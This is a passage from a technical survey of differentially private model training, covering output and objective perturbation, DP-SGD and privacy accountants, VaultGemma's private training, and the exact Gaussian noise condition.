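In the running example, τ = 10⁻⁶ adds 0.0002 to the sensitivity, or 5%. With τ = 10⁻⁴, the extra term is 0.02, five times the original sensitivity. This term does not shrink as n grows, so τ has to be smaller with more data. The developer also has to fix τ in advance and keep training until the gradient meets it.

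#### Choosing λ

Developers usually train models with several values of λ and keep the model that does best on held-out records. This choice depends on private data, and the noise added to the final weights does not account for the resulting privacy loss. Developers who have public data from the same population can use it to choose λ instead.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also designed a private procedure for choosing λ. It divides the data into m + 1 equal parts, trains a private model with a different λ on each of the first m parts, and counts the mistakes zᵢ that model i makes on the last part. It then releases model i with probability proportional to exp(−εzᵢ/2). Each record is in only one part, so the whole procedure satisfies the same ε as a single training run. With 99% probability, the chosen model makes at most 2 ln(100m)/ε more mistakes than the best one, which is 124 for five candidates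 at ε = 0.1. However, with five candidates, each model trains on only a sixth of the data, so its sensitivity is six times as large. Many experiments skip private tuning. Van der Maaten and Hannun, for example, say that for simplicity they ignore the privacy leak from tuning.

### Noise in the training objective

Chaudhuri and Monteleoni also proposed adding the noise before training. This method, objective perturbation, draws a random vector b, minimises

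J(θ) + (1/n) b·θ,

and releases the minimiser without further noise. The longer paper corrects an error in the 2008 argument for it.

The proof starts from the released weights θ and works out which noise vector b produced them. The gradient of the perturbed objective is zero at the minimum, so b must equal −n∇J(θ), and each θ can come from only one b. Changing one record changes the b that would produce the same θ by at most 2K. The noise b can therefore have a scale of 2K/ε, which depends on neither n nor λ.

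The map from the noise b to the parameters θ stretches space by different amounts for the two datasets, so the privacy analysis must correct for the resulting difference in output density. If the second derivative of the loss is at most c, the ratio of the two stretching factors is at most (1 + c/(nλ))², and the correction uses 2 ln(1 + c/(nλ)) of the privacy budget. For logistic regression c is 1/4, and in the running example the correction uses only 0.001 out of ε = 1. When nλ is small, the correction can exceed the whole budget, and the algorithm then increases the regularization penalty.

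In the running example, b has an expected length of about 1,570. In a direction where the data give the loss no curvature, only the penalty limits how far the noise moves the weights, and the shift can be up to 1,570/(nλ) ≈ 3.1 under both objective and output perturbation. If the data add a curvature of h in some direction, the shift under objective perturbation is multiplied by λ/(λ + h). With λ = 0.01 and h = 0.04, it is one fifth as large. Output perturbation adds the same noise in every direction, including those in which a small change in the weights increases the loss the most.

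Chaudhuri and colleagues bounded how far above its minimum the training objective ends up under output perturbation and under objective perturbation. The bound for output perturbation is (c + λ)/(2λ) times the bound for objective perturbation, a factor of 13 in the running example.

### The 2011 experiments

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested both methods on two datasets. Adult contains census-style records with 105 features after preprocessing, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They used 45,220 of these records. KDDCup99 describes network connections with 119 features, and the task is to detect denial-of-service attacks. They drew 70,000 records at random from about five million. They ran the private methods with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 and averaged the error over ten-fold cross-validation and 50 draws of the noise. The table gives the error at the best λ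 for each method.

| Dataset and model | Ordinary training | Output perturbation | Objective perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 15.3% | 24.0% | 21.6% |
| Adult, SVM | 15.2% | 23.8% | 20.5% |
| KDDCup99, logistic regression | 0.16% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| KDDCup99, SVM | 0.13% | 0.92% | 0.64% |

A classifier that always answers "below $50,000" has an error of about 25% on Adult, so output perturbation learned almost nothing there. On KDDCup99, always answering "no attack" gives an error of about 20%, and both private methods did far better.

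On Adult, most of the added error came from the regularization penalty. Output perturbation of logistic regression did best at λ = 0.01, where non-private training already had an error of 23.2%, 7.9 percentage points above the best non-private model. The noise added only 0.7 points. Objective perturbation could use a λ about three times smaller, at which non-private training had an error of 19.0% and the noise added 2.7 points. With λ at 10⁻⁴ or below, where non-private training did well, both private versions of logistic regression had errors above 50%.

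Chaudhuri and colleagues chose the λ values in the table non-privately, by comparing errors, because Adult was too small for their private procedure. They used that procedure on KDDCup99, with five candidates for λ, training sets of 60,000 to 120,000 records, and ε of 0.01 and 0.05. Objective perturbation had the lower error in every case.

### Weights from stochastic gradient descent

Large models rarely reach an exact minimum. Developers usually train them by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which goes through the records in random order and, after each one, moves the weights a small step against the gradient of that record's loss. In *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2016) bounded the sensitivity of the weights SGD produces, even if it stops before reaching the minimum.

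The argument compares two runs of SGD on neighbouring datasets, with the same starting point and the same order of records. The order does not depend on the data, so a guarantee that holds for every fixed order also holds for a random one.

Start with a convex loss and no penalty, a constant step size η, and a largest curvature of β. When both runs process the same record, the gap between them cannot grow as long as η is at most 2/β. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, the step multiplies the gap by 1 − ηh, which lies between −1 and 1. When the runs reach the record that differs, each moves by at most ηK, so the gap grows by at most 2ηK. This happens once per pass through the data, and after k passes

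Δ ≤ 2kηK.

With n = 50,000, ten passes over the data and a typical step size of 1/√n, the sensitivity Δ is 0.089. This is 22 times the 0.004 for the exact minimiser with λ = 0.01. More passes bring the weights closer to the minimum but also require more noise. In a test at ε = 4 on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 71% after one pass to 45% after 20.

A penalty removes this dependence on k if the steps shrink over time. Let the step size at step t be 1/(λt), and let aₜ be the gap after that step. The penalty multiplies the gap by at most 1 − 1/t, and the differing record adds at most 2K/(λt). Multiplying by t gives

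t·aₜ ≤ (t − 1)·aₜ₋₁, plus 2K/λ if step t uses the differing record.

After k passes there have been kn steps, k of them with that record, so kn·a ≤ 2kK/λ and

Δ ≤ 2K/(nλ).

The first few steps would be too long under this rule, so Wu and colleagues cap the step size at 1/β, and the bound still holds. It is the same as the bound for the exact minimiser, but it holds after any number of passes, whether or not training has converged. The published version replaces K with a larger constant that includes the slope of the penalty, but K is enough because that slope is the same function in both runs.

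The bound on the distance between models trained on neighbouring datasets holds only if both runs make the same number of passes. Wu and colleagues suggest stopping when the training error levels off, since the noise does not depend on the number of passes k. The two runs could then stop after different numbers of passes, and the bound would not apply.

#### Results and an error with batches

Wu and colleagues built their method into Bismarck, a system that trains models inside a database. The integration took about ten lines of Python because the method adds noise after training. Two earlier methods that add noise at every step needed changes deep in the code and ran two to three times slower with batches of ten records. The new method was up to four times as accurate as the earlier ones.

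Some of these results depend on a mistake in the sensitivity bounds for batches. Each step of SGD usually averages the gradients of a batch of b records, and Wu and colleagues divided both bounds by b. This is correct for constant steps, since the differing record contributes only 1/b of one step per pass, but it is wrong for the other bound. In the MNIST test with 20 passes, going from single records to batches of ten raised the accuracy from 45% to 71%.

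Dividing the sensitivity by the batch size b is wrong for shrinking step sizes, because batches also reduce the number of steps by a factor of b, which makes each step longer and cancels the reduction in sensitivity. For example, with the loss −θ·x, the procedure returns the mean of the inputs divided by λ for any batch size, and replacing one record can move that result by 2/(nλ). The tests with a penalty used batches of 50, so for logistic regression their noise was at least ten times too small for the stated ε, and their accuracy figures are too high.

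Adding noise at every training step also became more competitive as researchers learned to track the privacy loss of many steps more precisely. On MNIST at δ = 10⁻⁵, van der Maaten and Hannun found that one such method beat both output and objective perturbation.

#### Objective perturbation without an exact minimum

Objective perturbation also relies on an exact minimum, because its proof recovers b from the condition that the gradient is zero. The usual remedy was to add noise a second time, to the trained weights. Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, showed that this second addition is unnecessary for penalised models such as logistic regression. They draw the noise once, run ordinary gradient descent on the full dataset for a fixed number of steps, and release the result. After enough steps, each θ again corresponds to a single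 b within the relevant range, and the guarantee approaches the one for the exact minimum at a geometric rate. A sufficient number of steps is 2κ times a logarithm that grows slowly with n and d, where κ is the ratio of the objective's largest curvature to its smallest. In the running example, κ is 26.

### The best possible error and output perturbation in phases

Bassily and colleagues asked how accurate any private method can be. They considered losses with slope at most 1 and weights confined to a region of diameter 1, and measured how far the average training loss ends up above its minimum. For some datasets, every (ε, δ)-differentially private method exceeds the minimum by at least about

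√d/(εn),

and by at least d/(εn) if δ = 0. Setting constants aside, the running example gives 0.0006 and 0.016. If each loss also has substantial curvature of its own, the limit for (ε, δ) falls to d/(ε²n²).

With the loss −θ·x and weights of bounded norm, the best weights point in the direction of the data's mean, so a method that finds good weights also estimates the mean. Earlier work had shown how much noise a private mean of d attributes requires, and this limits how accurate privately trained weights can be. Bassily and colleagues matched the limits up to logarithmic factors, with noisy SGD for δ > 0 and a different technique for δ = 0. Objective perturbation also reaches an error of √d/(εn), up to logarithmic factors, if the loss is smooth enough.

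Adding noise once to the trained weights does not bring the error down to the limit. A penalty of strength λ can raise the loss by about λ, and the noise can raise it by about the noise's length, √d/(nλε). The sum is smallest when λ is the square root of √d/(εn), and the total error is then about the same size as λ. In the running example, the error is about 0.024, roughly 40 times the limit.

Bassily and colleagues reached the limit for strongly convex losses with δ = 0 by using the noisy weights only to mark out a small region that contains the true minimiser, then running a second private method inside it. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, Koren and Talwar, 2020) turned this idea into a method that uses only repeated output perturbation.

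The method works in phases, each using a separate share of the records. The first phase trains with a weak penalty and adds noise to the weights. The next phase uses a stronger penalty on the distance from those noisy weights instead of from zero, and again adds noise. Because the sensitivity proof holds for a penalty centred on any fixed point and each record enters only one phase, the whole sequence has the same ε and δ as a single phase.

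If each phase uses half as many records as the one before and a penalty eight times as strong, the sensitivity 2K/(nλ) falls by a factor of four from phase to phase, and so does the noise. The penalty adds an error of about λ times the squared distance between its centre and the best weights. From each phase to the next, λ rises eightfold but the squared distance falls sixteenfold, so this error halves and the early phases account for most of the total.

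A first penalty of strength λ₁ adds about λ₁ to the excess loss. The noise of the first phase has length about √d/(nλ₁ε), and through the next penalty it adds about λ₁ times the square of that length, or d/(n²ε²λ₁). The two terms are equal when λ₁ is √d/(nε), and their total is then also about √d/(nε), which matches the lower bound.

Feldman and colleagues stated their result for the loss on new data from the same population, which matters more to a developer than the loss on the training records. The excess is at most a constant times

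1/√n + √(d ln(1/δ))/(εn).

The first term is the error from learning on a finite sample, which also occurs in training without privacy. In the running example, the two terms are about 0.0045 and 0.0019 before constants, so privacy adds less error than the finite sample does. In general, the error from privacy stays below the error from sampling as long as d is small compared with ε²n.

For smooth losses, the method needs about n gradient computations, the same as ordinary training, whereas the previous optimal algorithm needed up to n^1.5. Non-smooth losses still require about n². *Bring Your Own Algorithm for Optimal Differentially Private Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2022) confirms that, for smooth convex losses, using a single penalty and adding noise once gives a suboptimal rate, while running phases with increasing penalties gives a nearly optimal one.

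Because of its noise formula, the version of the phased method that trains each phase to its minimum also has a guarantee for strongly convex losses that holds only for ε up to 2 ln(1/δ), which is 23 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Lowy and Razaviyayn point out this restriction in *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (2021) and remove it by using a Gaussian noise formula that is valid for every ε.

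## Deep networks: noise during training instead of after it, 2016–2026

The sensitivity bounds for output perturbation depend on a convex loss, which deep networks don't have. If two training runs differ in one record and the loss is convex, a step on a record they share never widens the gap between their weights. With a non-convex loss, the step can multiply the gap by up to 1 + ηβ, where η is the step size and β the largest curvature. Even at ηβ = 0.01, the bound grows by a factor of about 10⁴³ over 10,000 steps. The actual gap is probably far smaller, but nobody has proved a useful limit on it. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) explained that they didn't add noise to the finished weights because noise set for the worst case would destroy the model.

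A developer can still bound the sensitivity by scaling the final weights down, where necessary, to a length of at most R. Two such vectors are at most 2R apart, so Δ = 2R. With R = 10, d = 1 million, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the classical formula gives σ = 4.845 × 20 ≈ 97. The noise vector is then about 97 × √1,000,000 = 97,000 long, while the weights have length at most 10. Reducing R shrinks the noise in proportion, so its length stays about 9,700 times the maximum weight length. More data does not help, because n does not appear in this bound.

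### DP-SGD

Abadi and colleagues instead limited each record's effect on each training step. Their method, DP-SGD, builds on earlier noisy versions of stochastic gradient descent.

1. Draw a batch by including each of the n records with probability q, independently of the others. The expected batch size is b = qn.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each record in the batch separately, and clip it. A gradient no longer than C stays as it is, and a longer one shrinks to length C.
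3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add independent normal noise of standard deviation zC to every coordinate. The number z is the noise multiplier.
4. Divide the noisy sum by b and move the weights by η times the result, against the gradient.

After T such steps, the developer releases the weights.

Adding or removing a record changes the sum in step 3 by at most C, so each step is a Gaussian mechanism whose ratio of sensitivity to noise standard deviation is 1/z. (Replacing a record can change the sum by 2C.) Clipping limits the length of each gradient, so the guarantee holds for any loss function and any network, without the proof that convex models needed that no gradient exceeds some length K.

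The noise in the average gradient typically has length zC√d/b. With d = 1 million, z = 1 and b = 1,000, this equals C, the maximum length of an average of clipped gradients. Training can still make progress because the noise in different steps points in unrelated directions and partly cancels, while the useful part of the gradient changes direction slowly.

If the clipping norm C is too small, the clipped gradients may average to a misleading direction, and if it is too large, every step receives more noise than necessary. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. That median depends on the private data, so using its exact value leaks information that the privacy guarantee does not cover.

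### How much noise each step needs

If every record took part in every step, the rule for repeated Gaussian releases would apply, and T steps would have a combined ratio of √T/z. For 10,000 steps at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the classical formula would then require z ≈ 485.

Random batches reduce this a great deal, because a record is absent from most steps and the attacker does not know which ones. Measure the noisy sum along the direction of the record's gradient, in units of C, and subtract the contributions of the other records. Without the record, the result is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation z. With the record in the dataset, the mean is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The ratio of the two densities is

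1 − q + q·e^ℓ,

where ℓ is the privacy loss the step would have if the record were certain to take part. When q is small, the logarithm of this ratio is close to q(e^ℓ − 1), and its variance is about q²(e^(1/z²) − 1). For a large z that is roughly q²/z², the variance of the privacy loss of a single Gaussian release with ratio q/z. Over T steps the ratio becomes

q√T/z.

With q = 0.01, z = 4 and T = 10,000, or 100 passes through the data, the ratio is 0.25, compared with 25 without random batches.

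Abadi and colleagues proved that DP-SGD is (ε, δ)-differentially private if z is at least a constant times q√(T ln(1/δ))/ε, as long as ε is below another constant times q²T. The required noise still grows with the square root of the number of steps T, but it is also proportional to the sampling probability q.

### Privacy accountants

The approximation above shows how z, q and T interact, but it is not a guarantee. Developers therefore use a privacy accountant, a program that takes z, q, T and δ and returns an ε that provably holds. Since ε falls as z rises, they can search for the smallest z that meets the target ε.

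In 2016 the standard tool was the strong composition theorem, which adds up the (ε, δ) guarantees of the steps and ignores the shape of the noise. Abadi and colleagues replaced it with the moments accountant, which computes

α(λ) = ln E[exp(λL)]

for a range of positive numbers λ, where L is the privacy loss of one step. Because the noise in each step is fresh, the values of α(λ) add up over the steps. Markov's inequality then limits the chance of a large total loss:

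δ ≤ exp(Tα(λ) − λε),

and the accountant picks the λ that gives the best result.

For a normal loss with ratio r, the total Tα(λ) is λ(λ + 1)r²/2. In the example r = 0.25, so r²/2 = 1/32. Solving for ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ gives

ε = (λ + 1)/32 + 11.5/λ,

which is smallest near λ = 19, where ε ≈ 1.23. The moments accountant, which integrates the exact densities numerically, gives 1.26. The strong composition theorem gives 9.34 for the same training run. With four times as many passes, the two figures are 2.55 and 24.22.

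Ilya Mironov restated the same idea in 2017 as Rényi differential privacy, which bounds the Rényi divergence α(λ)/λ, a measure of the distance between two distributions. Rényi accountants are simple because their bounds add up, but the final conversion from a moment to a statement about δ overstates ε. If the total loss in the example were exactly normal with r = 0.25, the definition would hold at ε ≈ 0.93, while the conversion gives 1.23.

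Numerical accountants avoid this loss. They compute the distribution of one step's privacy loss on a fine grid, combine T copies of it, and find the δ for any given ε. Researchers call them lossless and until recently assumed that they always give the smaller ε.

Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, found an exception. Every accountant replaces the unknown neighbouring datasets with a pair of worst-case distributions. For a lossless accountant, this one pair must be at least as bad as the real one at every ε, whereas for a Rényi accountant it must be so only at one value of λ. When batches of fixed size are drawn under replacement, no single natural pair meets the lossless requirement, so lossless accountants combine two pairs and overstate the loss. Bok proved that a Rényi accountant can use one pair of two-dimensional normal mixtures, and obtained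 a smaller ε for some settings of z, q and T, but not all. Both bounds are valid, so a developer can compute both and report the smaller.

All these calculations assume a particular way of drawing batches. Abadi and colleagues analysed independent draws, but noted that in practice developers shuffle the records and cut the list into batches, which is faster. An ε computed for independent draws may not hold for shuffled data.

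#### The divisor

Under add/remove, the division in step 4 leaks information. It isn't post-processing, because the divisor b = qn depends on the private data. Neighbouring datasets have n and n + 1 records, so the division scales the noise slightly differently for each, and an attacker who sees a million noisy coordinates can measure that scale very precisely. For d = 1 million, n = 60,000 and 10,000 visible steps, the scale alone reveals as much as one Gaussian release with a ratio of about 2.4, nearly ten times the ratio of 0.25 in the example above.

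In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) showed that, with the division included, the guarantee weakens as the number of parameters grows. In one of their cases, an attacker who detects the record half the time has a false alarm rate below 20%, although the usual analysis gives a minimum of 40%. They also examined the division in Opacus, Meta's open-source library for DP-SGD. Versions 0.14 to 1.4 divide by qn, and version 1.5 first rounds qn down to a whole number. With rounding, adding one record usually leaves the divisor unchanged, but it increases the divisor by 1 when qn reaches or passes the next whole number. The problem disappears if the developer divides by a constant chosen without looking at the data, or uses a definition under which n is public.

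### Accuracy on images

Abadi and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on MNIST. At δ = 10⁻⁵ it reached 90% accuracy for ε = 0.5, 95% for ε = 2 and 97% for ε = 8, compared with 98.3% without privacy. Adding hidden units did not reduce accuracy, even though it increases the number of coordinates that receive noise. Batches of roughly √n records worked best, where n is the number of training records.

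CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training, was harder. Accuracy was 67%, 70% and 73% for ε = 2, 4 and 8, against about 80% without privacy. These models also benefited from first layers taken from a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset that Abadi and colleagues treated as public. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that the best private accuracy on CIFAR-10 in a 2022 survey was 60% at ε ≈ 1, and that models needed ε ≈ 8 to exceed 80%, whereas ordinary training exceeds 99%. At ε = 8 the factor e^ε is about 3,000, so the formal guarantee puts only a weak limit on a determined attacker.

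### When the developer publishes only the last model

The accountants bound the total privacy loss from releasing all T noisy gradients. The last model is a function of those gradients, so it has the same guarantee by post-processing. However, a developer who publishes only the last model reveals much less than the analysis assumes, and several groups have tried to prove a smaller loss for this case.

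For smooth and strongly convex losses, *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (2022) proves that the privacy loss of the last model stops growing with the number of steps, because each step pulls runs on neighbouring datasets closer together and fresh noise masks what remains of earlier differences. For linear regression with one pass through the data, *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues, 2025) approximates the distribution of the last weights directly, without clipping, though its privacy result relies on a conjecture that the approximation matches the real distribution.

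Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, extended the result to non-convex losses, provided that training keeps the weights inside a region of diameter D. Their proof assumes that the two runs may be as far apart as D at some step, then counts how well the noise of the later steps hides that distance. In the non-convex case, every step can stretch the distance by a factor c = 1 + ηβ, so later noise counts for less and less. Even infinitely many further steps leave a ratio of at least

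D√(c² − 1)/s,

where s is the standard deviation of the noise that one step adds to the weights.

For a deep network this limit is far too high to be useful. Suppose training uses all 50,000 records at every step, with C = 1, η = 0.1, z = 200 and T = 10,000. Ordinary composition under replacement gives a ratio of 2√T/z = 1. The noise per step is s = 0.1 × 200/50,000 = 0.0004, so with D = 20 and c as low as 1.01, the limit on this ratio is about 7,000. Composition gives the better bound for the first 500 billion steps. *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) also obtains a limit for non-convex losses, but it grows with the square of D, while the limit for convex losses is proportional to D.

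No proof can show, for all losses, that releasing only the last model leaks less than releasing the whole sequence. Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, constructed a loss function whose gradient uses the current weights to measure how strongly the latest step indicates the record's presence, and keeps a running total of this evidence in the weights, so the last model leaks exactly as much as the whole sequence. Such a loss would not be used in practice, so a better bound may still be possible for ordinary networks. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) limits how much better it could be. When the batch is large relative to the noise, hiding the intermediate models gives no extra protection in the worst case. With small batches it may give some, but the privacy loss from a record levels off at a positive value, whereas for convex losses it fades towards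 zero. Developers of deep networks therefore report the ε for the full sequence.

### VaultGemma

The largest language model that developers have trained from scratch with differential privacy and released with open weights is VaultGemma, which Google published in 2025. It has one billion parameters. The training data are the 13 trillion tokens (word fragments) that Google used for its Gemma 2 models, cut into sequences of 1,024 tokens. *VaultGemma* (2025) gives these settings:

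| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Unit of privacy | one sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| ε | 2.0 |
| δ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Noise multiplier z | 0.614 |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Steps | 100,000 |

The guarantee compares training with a sequence to training with a blank in its place, and a numerical accountant computed ε.

With z = 0.614 and about a billion parameters, the noise in the average gradient has a norm of only about 0.04C because the batch is large. The team used 2,048 of Google's TPU chips and shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens, partly to make the large batches feasible. According to *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (Kalinin and Pagh, 2026), the training run needed quadrillions of normal draws.

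Most of the privacy protection comes from drawing the batches at random. The data contain about 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence enters about four of the 100,000 batches. If an attacker knew which batches contained a given sequence, the same noise would guarantee only ε ≈ 25. The developers therefore had to make the sampling truly random, which they did inside the data loader, padding or cutting each batch to a fixed size.

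One weakness of the guarantee is that, with 12.7 billion sequences, δ is slightly above 1/n instead of far below it, though a smaller δ also holds at a larger ε. Another is that the guarantee protects individual sequences of text rather than whole documents or people. A long document fills several sequences, and sampling for the training mixture can include the same document up to seven times. For a sequence that appears seven times, the standard conversion gives ε = 14 with a much larger δ.

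The loss in accuracy is large. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of VaultGemma with that of Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likely next sentence) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
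| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3's newer training recipe also contributes to the gap, along with noise and clipping. The loss is greatest on recalling facts, as one would expect, because limiting the influence of any single sequence makes it hard to learn a fact that appears in only a few. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the share of correct claims in texts that the models wrote. On AI topics, it was 43% for VaultGemma, 52% for Gemma 3 1B and 28% for GPT-2. On science topics, it was 39% for both VaultGemma and GPT-2, and 50% for Gemma 3.

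The VaultGemma team also tested for memorised text. They gave VaultGemma and ordinary Gemma models the first 50 tokens of about a million training excerpts and checked whether each model continued with the next 50. Every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some of the excerpts, at least approximately, but VaultGemma reproduced none. This result is consistent with the privacy guarantee, but the test covers only one kind of attack. At ε = 2, the guarantee still allows an attacker who starts from even odds to guess correctly up to 88% of the time whether a given sequence was in the training data.

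### A network that produces the weights

DP-SGD adds noise to the gradient of every model parameter at every training step. This noise harms the model most when a developer has few private records. Nishikawa, Takakura and Hasegawa (2026), in *Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise*, avoided both the per-parameter noise and the repetition with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. They trained it on public data and then gave it the private records only once.

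DP-DeepSets turns each private record into a short vector of D numbers, clips it to length C, averages the vectors over all N records and adds Gaussian noise to the average. A second part of the hypernetwork turns the noisy average into the weights. The noise is calibrated to a mean of clipped vectors, the simplest case, with sensitivity Δ = 2C/N. Generating the weights from the noisy average is post-processing, so they have the same privacy guarantee, however many there are.

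For N = 128, C = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the classical formula gives σ ≈ 0.076. If D is 64, the noise vector has length about 0.6, while the average has length at most 1. This noise is substantial, but Nishikawa and colleagues also add such noise while training the hypernetwork on public data, so it learns to produce usable weights despite it.

In theory, the advantage comes from patterns learned from the public data. Nishikawa and colleagues analysed linear regression with d weights, where the later weights tend to be much smaller than the earlier ones. A hypernetwork that has learned this pattern can keep only the few numbers that matter. They proved that full-batch DP-SGD has a squared error of at least about d³/(ε²N²), up to a ceiling, while the error that noise causes in DP-DeepSets depends mainly on the number of weights that matter. However, the bound for DP-DeepSets also contains the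 term d²/√M, where M is the number of public datasets. Ignoring constants, reducing this term below 0.1 when d = 100 would take about ten billion public datasets.

The experiments used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages. DP-DeepSets produced a small set of additional weights (a LoRA) that adapts the model to a private collection of 128 images. Nishikawa and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into a public and a private half, trained the hypernetwork on 30,000 overlapping collections from the public half, and tested it on 100 collections from the private half. They scored the images by FID, which measures the distance between generated and real images (lower is better). DP-SGD became much worse as ε fell below 16. DP-DeepSets performed almost as well at about ε = 1 as at larger ε, and beat two methods that also used the public images.

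Nishikawa and colleagues drew their public and private images from the same dataset, which is about as favourable as public data can be. A hospital with unusual scans would not have public data that similar. The experiments covered only image generation with very small private datasets, where DP-SGD is weakest. The paper's stated noise formula holds only for ε below 1, so the results at ε = 2 and above need a different calculation to support their privacy guarantee.

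### Certified bounds on the weights

Another response to the missing sensitivity bound is to compute one for the dataset at hand. *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) does this with Abstract Gradient Sampling (AGS). While training the model, AGS computes lower and upper limits for every weight that would still hold at the end of training if up to k records were changed. At each step, it assumes that the k changed records push every weight as far as clipping allows in the most harmful direction.

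The width of these limits bounds how far one record can move the weights near the actual dataset, which may be much less than the worst case over all datasets. The developer cannot use this number directly, because it depends on the private data and the scale of the noise would reveal it. AGS therefore uses smooth sensitivity, a technique from 2007. Let Aₖ bound the effect of one more changed record on any dataset that differs from the real one in up to k records. The noise scale is proportional to the largest value of

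e^(−βk)·Aₖ

over all k, where β here is a small discount rate. This quantity changes by at most a factor e^β between neighbouring datasets, so it can safely set the noise. AGS then adds the noise once to the final weights, drawn from a Cauchy distribution for δ = 0 or a Laplace distribution for δ > 0. It can also add noise at chosen points during training and restart the limits from the noisy weights, at the price of a larger total ε.

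The number of parameters p limits the method severely. With Laplace noise, β must be at most

ε / (2p(1 + 2 ln(2p/δ))).

For p = 9, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this is about 0.0019, so the discount reaches one half after about 370 changed records, and the limits must stay narrow for hundreds of them. For a million parameters, the discount would reach one half after about 70 million changed records. The bound also adds up the widths for all the weights. Ghitu and Wicker therefore recommend AGS for compact models or for the small trainable part of a larger one.

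Their tests stay within that range. One classifier labels IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, using eight numbers that summarise the output of a public text model. Another, with 45 parameters, tells apart the first five MNIST digits. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, AGS matched the accuracy of ordinary training on both tasks. So did DP-SGD with the same batch size and learning rate, once Ghitu and Wicker accounted for its steps exactly. AGS had a clearer advantage over this matched DP-SGD on a synthetic dataset of 200 points, starting at ε = 5. With δ = 0, AGS needed ε = 15 on the digits and ε = 5 on the reviews to match ordinary training.

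Computing the limits takes roughly four times as much computation as a normal training run, and AGS repeats this for each of up to ten values of k. Ghitu and Wicker also combined the two approaches on SST-2, a collection of sentences labelled by sentiment. They fine-tuned a text model with DP-SGD and trained its final layer with AGS. DP-SGD alone did better in most settings, but the combination did better when the private dataset had 10,000 sentences.

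## The exact noise level and the errors it exposed, 2018–2026

The classical formula σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε contains two approximations. Its proof requires the privacy loss to exceed ε with probability at most δ, which is stricter than the definition of differential privacy. It then replaces that probability with a simple upper bound. In 2018 Balle and Wang removed both approximations with the analytic Gaussian mechanism, which uses the smallest σ that satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for a given Δ. Compared with this exact value, the classical formula adds more noise than necessary at small ε and too little at large ε.

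### Why the tail condition asks for too much

Let p and p′ be the densities of the output under neighbouring datasets D and D′. For any set S of outputs, the quantity

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] − e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

is the integral of p − e^ε·p′ over S. The definition requires it to be at most δ for every S. Points where p exceeds e^ε·p′ increase the integral and all other points reduce it, so the worst set, S*, contains exactly the points where p exceeds e^ε·p′. These are the outputs whose privacy loss is above ε. A mechanism is therefore (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if, for all neighbours,

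Pr[M(D) ∈ S*] − e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S*] ≤ δ.

The classical proof bounds only Pr[M(D) ∈ S*], the tail of the privacy loss, by δ. This is sufficient because differential privacy requires Pr[M(D) ∈ S*] − e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S*] ≤ δ, and the subtracted term is never negative. It isn't necessary, because outputs in S* also occur under D′, so the tail can exceed δ while the difference stays within it.

The difference matters most when ε is small. The loss of a Gaussian mechanism has a positive mean, so at ε = 0 it exceeds ε more than half the time, however large σ is. The tail condition therefore never gives a δ below one half, even though the true δ falls towards zero as σ grows and the two output distributions become almost identical.

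### The exact condition

Write Φ(x) for the probability that a normal number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most x. Under D, the privacy loss is normal with mean η = Δ²/(2σ²) and variance 2η, so it exceeds ε with probability Φ(Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ). Under D′, the same log-ratio of p to p′ has mean −η and the same variance, so it exceeds ε with probability Φ(−Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ). Substituting both gives

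Φ(Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ.

This covers neighbours whose outputs lie exactly Δ apart. Closer pairs are safer because outputs Δ/2 apart with noise σ are as hard to tell apart as outputs Δ apart with noise 2σ, and adding extra noise is post-processing, which cannot weaken privacy.

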